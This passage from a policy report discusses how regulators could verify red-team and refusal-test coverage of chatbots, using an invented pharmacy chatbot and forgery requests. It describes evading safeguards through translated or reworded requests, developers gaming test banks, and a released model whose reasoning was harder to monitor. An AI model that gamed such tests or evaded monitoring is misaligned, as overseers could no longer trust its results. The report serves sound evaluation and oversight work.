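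| Whether the model answers when it should | 500 | 20 for each listed subject, such as history or health | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The banks must cover every language the service supports and every kind of output it produces, such as text and images. Companies must update them at least monthly. The 90% requirement is in the main text of the standard. The bank sizes, the samples and the two refusal thresholds are in an appendix of reference methods.

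This is a stopping rule in Zhu and colleagues' sense, because a company can calculate whether it has passed. The third bank also prevents a model from passing by refusing everything. The samples are large enough to measure common failures well. For example, a model that gives unsafe answers to 12% of the questions has at most about a 3% chance of reaching 90% on a random sample of 1,000.

However, a model can meet an overall pass rate while failing completely on one type of risk. Suppose a refusal bank has exactly 500 questions, 20 of them about terrorism, and a model answers all 20 but refuses the other 480. A random sample of 300 would contain about 12 of the 20, and the threshold allows 15 failures, so the model would pass about 95% of the time. The authorities could prevent this by setting a threshold for each type, although 12 questions would be too few to measure any type precisely.

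The per-type minimums apply only to the number of questions, and the instructions for the banks don't require paraphrases, translations of the same question, long conversations or repeated tries. A bank with 50 plainly worded questions about each major risk could meet the minimums without showing how the model responds to disguised requests. The standard requires companies to monitor for malicious inputs, but it doesn't set a number of test attacks for that requirement.

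The 90% rate applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a company can't reach it by adding a filter. This avoids the ambiguity in the o3-mini tests by Arrieta and colleagues, where blocked prompts counted as safe responses. A model could therefore fall short of the standard even if a filter kept every unsafe answer from users.

The standard also suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again, which is a good way to repair known faults. But the instructions for the assessment banks don't require their questions to differ from those used for training. If a company uses the same questions for both, the pass rate will partly measure how well the model has learned them, and the monthly updates will help only if they add enough new questions.

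In a translator's note, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

### California and the voluntary US tests

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law's thresholds for such risks include more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. When developers release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

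The law doesn't specify which transformations developers must test or how many variants they must send. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report on how California should implement the law, describes the approach as trusting companies to design suitable practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

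A company could meet SB 53 with very little coverage if its framework promised very little, while a company that promised tests in 20 languages would risk a penalty for running only five. This gives cautious companies a reason to make vague promises. Publishing the frameworks partly offsets this, because customers, researchers and legislators can compare them. Singer and colleagues argue that California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models, and they see the law partly as a way to gather evidence for later rules.

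In August 2026, the White House completed a framework, ordered by President Trump on 2 June, for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the government invites companies to submit models before release but doesn't compel them to. Because a company with a worrying model can decline, the tests can't guarantee that every leading model gets the same scrutiny.

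The federal tests also measure what a model can do, whereas a test of refusals measures what it will do when asked. A model that can't write a working attack may not need strong safeguards against that use, but one that can will need them in every language and format it accepts. A thorough test of hacking ability would show whether a model needs its safeguards tested across those languages and formats, but it would not test the safeguards themselves.

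### Guidance on measuring and testing

Official guidance carries no penalties, but some of it defines what a test result means more precisely than the laws do. In February 2026, NIST published AI 800-3, a guide to the statistics of benchmark tests. According to *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026), the guide distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The two need different calculations, and evaluators often confuse them.

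The difference can be large when a test contains many variants of a few requests. Suppose the pharmacy sends 64 variants of each of 50 seed requests, and the chatbot fails on 48 variants of each of two seeds and on nothing else. It has failed on 96 of 3,200 variants, which is exactly 3% of these responses. But the pharmacy has only 50 seeds from which to estimate the share of all similar seeds that have such a weakness. Two of the 50 have it, so the estimate is 4%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 14%.

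NIST's guide recommends considering generalised linear mixed models for such data. In a simple version for the pharmacy, the log-odds of failure for any variant of seed i would be

ln[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)] = μ + bᵢ

where pᵢ is the chance of failure, μ is a typical level for all seeds, and bᵢ is how much harder or easier seed i is for the chatbot. The tester estimates how widely the bᵢ vary, which shows how much results might change with new seeds. More terms could represent language or writing style. The method gives more precise estimates than simpler ones if the model fits the data, but the tester has to choose a suitable model, and no formula can account for kinds of request that the test left out.

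When NIST released the guide, it was also seeking comments on a draft of AI 800-2, which covers how to design, run and use automated benchmark tests of language models. Both documents help readers judge how far a test result applies. Others decide whether the result is good enough, and neither document authorises a model's release.

IMDA, the government agency that oversees Singapore's digital economy, published its voluntary *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* in January 2026. Its advice is more practical, and it covers finished applications, so it suits the pharmacy better than the European Code does. The variations it recommends include wording, spelling mistakes, prompt format, direct and indirect questions, and whether the user is an ordinary customer or an attacker. It also recommends repeating runs on at least part of the test set and red-teaming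 longer conversations.

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wide one, but stresses that there is no "magic number". Riskier applications need more unusual cases. Each organisation sets its own pass mark, and should do so before testing so that the results don't influence its choice. It can adjust the mark afterwards if it has a good reason, such as a new safeguard elsewhere in the system.

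For illegal or extremely harmful content, the kit recommends a threshold of zero failures on the benchmark. This makes sense as a rule for deciding what to fix, since nobody should ignore a known failure of this kind, but it is weaker as evidence of safety. Even if 200 prompts were independent and the application failed on none of them, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate would be about 1.5%. With 50 prompts, it would be about 6%. IMDA acknowledges that an application that passes may still fail in unusual cases.

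The kit underestimates how many prompts it takes to find rare failures. A footnote gives roughly 10,000 prompts per risk category as enough to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. With 10,000 independent prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure is only 63% (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰), and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000. The higher number strengthens IMDA's conclusion that sending huge numbers of prompts may be an impractical way to find rare failures.

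The kit also describes Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies. It has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, which agencies can change. The pass mark is below 100% because most users won't attempt sophisticated attacks and no application can stop every attack. But a single failure on a serious matter, such as harmful specialist advice, requires investigation whatever the overall score. This avoids the main weakness of a single pass rate, provided the agency has correctly identified which matters are serious.

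International standards bodies are developing common methods for testing AI systems in the ISO/IEC 42119 series. Its second part, an overview published in 2025, builds on the older ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software testing standards, which include combinatorial and metamorphic testing. More parts are planned, on subjects such as red-teaming. Standards like these can help two testers use the same method and describe it in the same terms. But readers who are told only that a company followed a standard still don't know which factors it varied, which combinations it covered or what it found.

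### Counts, methods and reasons

Most of these rules rely mainly on one of three kinds of requirement, but some combine them. DO-178C, for example, specifies a method and requires an explanation for every gap.

| Requirement | Examples | What a regulator can check easily | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed counts | China's question banks and pass rates | Whether the company ran enough questions and reached the required rate | The questions may be easy or repetitive, and the failures may all concern one serious risk |
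| Named methods | MC/DC for aircraft software, fuzz testing for medical devices | Whether the company used the method | Without a clear end point, as with fuzzing, a brief effort can satisfy the same wording as a thorough one |
| Reasoned justification | The EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 | Whether the company gave reasons and followed its own plan | The company may choose a standard that it already meets, and regulators need expertise to challenge it |

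## What evidence of coverage a regulator could require

Counts, named methods and written reasons all leave gaps, so a regulator might ask for more direct evidence of how much the tests covered. The eight main options differ widely in cost and in who could check them.

| Evidence | Main cost | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| A declared list of variants, with exclusions | A few days of staff time | Anyone who can read the list |
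| A t-way coverage figure | Very little, once each test has labels | Anyone with the test log |
| Metamorphic results, with the judge's error rates | People to read responses | Fluent readers with a sample of responses |
| A discovery curve and residual-risk estimate | Sorting every failure | Someone who can see the failures and sort them again |
| Failure counts, with dependence and upper limits | Writing many separate seed requests | A statistician with the counts for each seed |
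| A positive control | Building and testing a faulty copy | Someone who can run the tests on the copy |
| Variants held by an independent tester | Paying the tester and replacing used variants | The tester, under a regulator's supervision |
| Events that trigger a new test | Repeated testing | A regulator with records of changes and incidents |

### The list and its combinations

The declared list shows what the developer claims to have covered, and most of the other figures mean little without it. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), NAAIMES (formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes) advises outside evaluators to state what a test covers and what it leaves out. The guidance doesn't cover refusal tests, but this advice suits them equally well.

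A developer could game the list by dropping a language in which the chatbot does badly or by adding changes that make no difference. If the pharmacy replaced its four writing styles with four kinds of punctuation, it would still have 1,024 variants and could report full coverage. A regulator can make this harder by asking for the reason behind each exclusion and comparing the list with a sample of real requests.

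A t-way coverage figure is the percentage of combinations of t features that the tests included. Software can calculate it from the test log, but the result depends on the tester's labels. If the log describes an English email with a Swahili greeting as a Swahili email, the software will count a pair that nobody has tested. A developer can also merge levels. If the pharmacy combined Hindi and Swahili into "other languages", it could cover that level with Hindi alone. The regulator should therefore read a random sample of the variants. It should also ask for the value of t and the number of runs per combination, as well as the percentage.

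### Responses and failures

Metamorphic test results show whether a chatbot treats reworded requests alike and responds sensibly when a change adds or removes harm, but a developer can choose relations that the chatbot already satisfies. A developer can also make the automated judge look more accurate by checking it on easy cases. Suppose a judge catches 99% of responses that give full forgery instructions but only 50% of those that give partial help. If half of the real failures are partial, it catches about 75% overall, but a check that used only full instructions would give 99%. NAAIMES recommends checking automated judges against human judgements on a representative sample, and warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score easily.

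A discovery curve and residual-risk estimate show how likely the same search is to find a new kind of failure. They are probably the easiest of the eight to manipulate, because broad categories and repetitive searches both make testing look nearly complete. To check them, a regulator would have to see the failures and sort them into categories it had set beforehand. The curve and estimate are more useful to a developer deciding where to search next than as a condition for release.

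A reader can use failure counts to work out how high the failure rate could be, if the developer also reports how strongly variants of the same seed tend to fail together. The main danger is that a developer keeps testing and reports only the good results. A chatbot that fails 1% of the time will probably fail at least once in a batch of 300 independent tests, but if its developer runs 20 such batches, there is a 63% chance that at least one will have no failures.

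Kaur recommends pre-registration to prevent this. Before deciding on release, developers would record the harms they are testing for, the failure rates they want to detect, how they will choose prompts, and what results would lead to which decision. They should also record their stopping rule. UK AISI has released a tool called optstop, which keeps an evaluation running where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimates are precise or stable enough. This is a sound way to save computing time if the developer chooses the rule in advance, but not if the developer stops as soon as the results look good.

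### Controls, outside testers and new tests

A positive control shows whether the tests can find a known failure. The easiest way to game it is to plant an obvious fault, so a regulator could choose the fault itself and not tell the testers what it is. Kaur notes that AI companies routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their tests catch the fault. The pharmacy can't retrain the closed model it rents, but it could make a faulty copy of its chatbot by adding a hidden instruction to help with some forgeries.

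An independent tester can use undisclosed variants of requests to check whether a chatbot resists requests its developer couldn't train on, provided the developer's system doesn't record them. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that Anthropic says it gives external evaluators access with settings that prevent content from being stored. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods do too little to protect both sides' secrets, especially the evaluators'.

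A developer could also weaken an outside test by restricting it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often get limited access, information and time. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that Britain's AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. A rule requiring outside testing would therefore also have to set minimum terms for access.

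The tester may also need to be independent of whoever sets the standard. In the US framework for testing models' hacking abilities, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models and government agencies make the final decision. These centres don't depend on developers for money and already have secure facilities and technical staff, but involving them would add time and expense.

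Retesting rules stop developers from using old evidence for a changed product. Triggers could include a new model or filter, a new language in the customer logs, a newly published family of attacks, or a confirmed failure in use. A developer might split a large update into small ones to avoid a retest, so the rules should compare each new version with the last version tested, not the last one released. More frequent audits keep the evidence relevant but create friction for development and safety teams, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). The pharmacy could reduce this friction by running a short test after each small change and the full test after larger ones.

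### Kaur's reporting template

In July 2026, Kaur proposed a template for reporting a red-team test that found no failures. A developer would complete it once for each harm and each model, before using the result to argue that the model is safe. The template has 22 fields, grouped here by subject.

| Subject | Fields |
|---|---|
| The test | Harm category, with the threat it represents; elicitation procedure; trial unit (prompt, campaign or replication) |
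| Counts | Nominal sample size; event count, or number of failures; generations per prompt; intra-cluster correlation; effective sample size |
| Limits | Upper confidence bound; clustering-adjusted bound |
| Ability to detect | Minimum detectable effect; observed power; elicitation rate for an unsafe model; elicitation rate for an acceptable model; per-trial discrimination, or how much evidence one clean run provides |
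| Conclusion | Evidentiary threshold; achieved likelihood ratio; claim licensed; position relative to the boundary beyond which no feasible test is large enough |
| Wider relevance | Distributional coverage, or distance from real requests; semantic consistency across types of transformation; out-of-distribution gap, based on held-out attacks |

Kaur argues that providing most of this evidence involves reporting existing information, not making new measurements. In nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and tests. None of the documents had the information about dependence that a reader would need to interpret that result.

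The most useful field is probably "claim licensed", because the developer must fill it with a statement that the test supports. For a harm that may occur once in 10,000 requests, a developer with 520 clean tests would have to say that the rate could be as high as one in 174. If the developer said only that the model produced no harmful output, readers would get a much better impression of the model's safety.

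The template has no fields for the declared list, the combinations covered, the judge's error rates or the events that trigger a new test. A developer could choose types of transformation that the model already handled well, then report good consistency across them. A regulator that adopted the template would need to add these fields.

### A completed statement for the pharmacy

The pharmacy's statement might look like this, with invented results:

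| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | Helping a customer forge a prescription |
| Date and version | List fixed on 2 November 2026; tests run on 9 November on model 4.2 with filter 1.7 |
| Declared list | The original 1,024 variants; no images, French or conversations longer than ten messages, with a reason for each exclusion |
| Tests | 200 seed requests, drawn at random from a pool of 2,000, with 16 variants each, for a total of 3,200 tests |
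| Combinations | Every pair of levels for every seed; each of the 1,024 variants at least three times across all seeds |
| Failures | None: the judge flagged 96 responses, and people read them all |
| Judge | Caught 180 of 200 known failures; wrongly flagged 12 of 400 acceptable responses |
| Harmless versions of the requests | 30 refusals in 600 tests, or 5% |
| Correlation within seeds | 0.1, from tests of an earlier version |
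| Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence | 0.09% if the tests were independent; 0.16% with the correlation; 0.17% after also allowing for failures the judge missed |
| Residual risk | No useful estimate, because there were no failures to sort |
| Positive control | For a copy that helps with 1% of Swahili emails, the tests found the fault in 17 of 20 attempts |
| Outside tester | 200 requests from each of two families of transformation not on the list; 6 failures, all in one family |
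| Next test | After any change to the model or filter, a confirmed failure in use, or six months |

The statement allows the pharmacy to say, "In the version we tested, the chatbot helped with fewer than 0.2% of forgery requests like those on our list, counting all variants equally, at 95% confidence." Rounding up from 0.17% leaves a little room for error in the judge's detection rate. The correlation matters more, because if it were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the limit would be about 0.24% and the pharmacy couldn't make this claim. A regulator should therefore ask to see the earlier tests that the correlation came from.

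The pharmacy can't claim that fewer than one in 500 people who try to forge a prescription with its chatbot will succeed, because people can choose how to word a request and can try again. In the family of transformations where the outside tester found failures, 6 of 200 requests succeeded, or 3%. If each try were independent, someone using that kind of transformation would have about an even chance of succeeding within 23 tries. The pharmacy has to fix this weakness and then test the chatbot again.

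Swahili emails make up one sixteenth of the variants, so a fault that affects 1% of them raises the average failure rate by only about 0.06 percentage points. The chatbot could have such a fault and still be well within the 0.2% limit, but the positive control shows that the tests would probably have found it.

### Severe and rare harms

For a more serious harm, the same clean result should count for less. Kaur sets the required strength of evidence with the formula

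τ = 1/(L × O₀)

where L is how many times worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one, and O₀ is the odds, before testing, that the model is unsafe. A clean result has to multiply those odds by τ or less. The table gives the number of independent clean tests needed if the odds start even, with a bottom row that extends Kaur's calculation to a greater loss.

| Loss from a wrong release, compared with a needless delay | 1% failure rate | 0.1% failure rate | 0.01% failure rate |
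|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as bad | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 times as bad | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| 1,000 times as bad | 1,372 | 13,806 | 138,145 |

The number of tests only triples if the loss is 100 times as bad, but it grows about 100-fold if the failure is 100 times as rare. Severity still has a large effect on the number of tests in practice, because people tolerate fewer cases of a severe harm. Suppose the chatbot receives 100,000 forgery requests a year. A regulator might tolerate 100 successes if the medicine were a skin cream but only ten if it were a strong painkiller. The unacceptable failure rate would be 0.1% for the cream and 0.01% for the painkiller. The pharmacy's 3,200 related tests aren't enough for either, even in the top row.

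For harms that are both severe and very rare, enlarging the list of tests eventually becomes impractical. Kaur uses 100,000 independent tests as an example of a feasible maximum. At a failure rate of 0.001%, a regulator who considers a wrong release 100 times as bad as a delay would need 921,028 tests. Kaur argues that the developer should then state that clean results can't certify the model, and name the other evidence it relies on.

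Expert attacks might provide some of that evidence. In Kaur's illustration, an attack campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. At those rates, three independent failed campaigns would divide the odds that the model is unsafe by 729. Measuring the real rates requires good positive controls.

For a minor harm that would occur often, a regulator could ask for little more than a declared list of transformations and failure counts. For a forged painkiller prescription, it should also require a positive control, human checks of the judge and outside variants. For a harm that could kill many people, it should add repeated expert attacks and evidence that doesn't depend on refusals, such as tests of whether the model has the dangerous knowledge.

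### Fixed minimums or a reasoned case

A regulator also has to decide whether to set minimums, such as 3,000 independent tests in ten languages, or let each developer argue that its own tests are enough.

Fixed minimums make products easier to compare and rules easier to enforce. *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argues for specifying tests so clearly that a regulator in one country can interpret results from an evaluator in another. It adds that leading developers have asked for clearer guidance on compliance. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to "mitigate the risks"* counts 107 uses of the word "appropriate" in the safety and security section of a version of the EU's Code of Practice. It argues that such wording gives the regulator too much power and leaves developers unsure what they will have to do.

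Opponents reply that nobody knows enough to choose the right minimums. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus and notes that most AI risk management standards predate the most advanced general-purpose systems. Singer and colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks. Publishing a list of required tests also gives developers an incentive to train their models on those tests.

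Supporters of fixed minimums can answer the objection about training by fixing only the number and type of tests, while an independent body writes the requests, keeps them secret and replaces them regularly. But this doesn't help if the number or type is wrong. Under a ten-language minimum, the pharmacy would have to test languages its customers don't use, and could still miss a fault in an eleventh.

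A reasoned case can suit the product better, but it lets the developer set the standard it then meets. Martino Lena accepts that regulators may be unable to set good safety standards for such a fast-moving technology, and proposes another way to limit developers' discretion. The EU's AI Office would maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life at which developers must make judgement calls, including when to stop testing. The taxonomy could follow the stages already in the Code, from identifying risks to monitoring a released model. Developers would record each decision and the principles behind it under the relevant heading. They could still decide as they liked, but the Office could compare their decisions, identify consistent outliers, and challenge their reasons.

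One of Martino Lena's examples concerns OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway and treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Lena argues that better science alone can't settle whether that was acceptable, so the company should have to present it as a choice. The same applies to coverage. If one developer stopped testing when its budget ran out and another stopped after 3,000 clean tests, reporting both stopping rules under a shared heading would make the difference easy to see. But the taxonomy sets no minimum, so a developer could openly report a poor stopping rule and still comply.

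Someone therefore has to check the reasons against evidence. Singer and colleagues want stronger evaluation of models, and they want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Incident reports would reveal some failures that a developer's tests had missed and would help a regulator enforce retesting rules. They also treat the amount of detail in companies' published frameworks as an important choice for the state. If a company writes only "we test in several languages" in its framework, a regulator has almost nothing to check.

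Britain's AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that it isn't seeking to mandate requirements. It wants to work with developers and others on practices that could later inform formal technical standards. The paper also says that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model. That is a reason to develop the new practices quickly, but companies could decline to follow them as long as they are voluntary.

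Regulators could fix the format of test reports and let developers justify the scope of their tests. Every developer can report its number of tests and failures, the dates, the judge's error rates and the method of calculating limits in the same way. Scope is less suited to a fixed rule because the right languages and transformations depend on the product and on who might attack it. For harms common enough to measure, regulators could also set a minimum number of independent tests, because the arithmetic is the same for every model.

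### The burden on small developers

For a small company, the main expense may be people's time. Of the 3,200 requests in the pharmacy's test, 2,400 are translations, which would take a fluent speaker 40 hours to check at one minute each. Reading the 96 flagged responses and labelling 600 more to measure the judge's errors takes about another 12 hours. A large AI company could easily spare this time, but a local pharmacy with one chatbot might decide to test only in English or not to offer other languages.

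Exempting small companies would be simple but risky, because a small company can offer a chatbot that does serious harm. It makes more sense to base the requirements on the possible harm and the number of people who could cause or suffer it. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's AI evaluation institute advises evaluators with limited resources to first ask what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. They can then run light tests and go further only if those reveal something worth pursuing. This saves effort when failures are common, but a light test that finds nothing is weak evidence that rare failures are absent.

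Companies can also share some of the work. A government institute could maintain checked translations and labelled responses for many small companies to use. The developer of the underlying model could supply evidence about the model. The pharmacy would then have to test only its own instructions, its filter and how they work with the model.

A developer can sometimes use evidence from one of its models for another. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that releases three related models at once. If the company can show that the most capable model is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, the Code's provision for "safer models" can reduce the work for those two. The company should still run a short test of refusals on each model.

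### Publishing results without helping attackers

A detailed report can help attackers as well as regulators. If the pharmacy published a table showing that its chatbot helps with forgery in 10% of Swahili emails requesting it, anyone who sent seven such emails would have about even odds of getting help. The same table would be very useful to a regulator or to another pharmacy using the same model.

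The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three levels of disclosure for tests of biological risks: public, limited to trusted experts, and private. Information would reach a wider audience only when there was high confidence that sharing it would do no harm. In *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026), the Canadian AI Safety Institute similarly recommends that evaluators explain a test's purpose, methods, system settings and uncertainties, but withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the test.

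Too much secrecy prevents outsiders from judging the standard itself. In August 2026, the White House announced that it had completed its voluntary testing framework but did not release the document or the measures it would use (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Outsiders couldn't tell from the announcement how demanding the standard was.

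The pharmacy could publish its overall counts, limits, exclusions and judge's error rates, since an attacker can't learn from them which request to send. It could give the results for each language and format to the regulator and the outside tester, then publish them after fixing the weaknesses. It could keep the wording of successful variants private for longer, because similar chatbots may still have the same fault.

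The pharmacy can keep its list private and still prove that it didn't change the list after seeing the results. Before testing, it can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the list's full text. The regulator can later calculate the code from the list it receives and compare it with the published one, since even a one-word change would produce a different code. The hash doesn't show whether the list was any good, so the regulator still has to read it.
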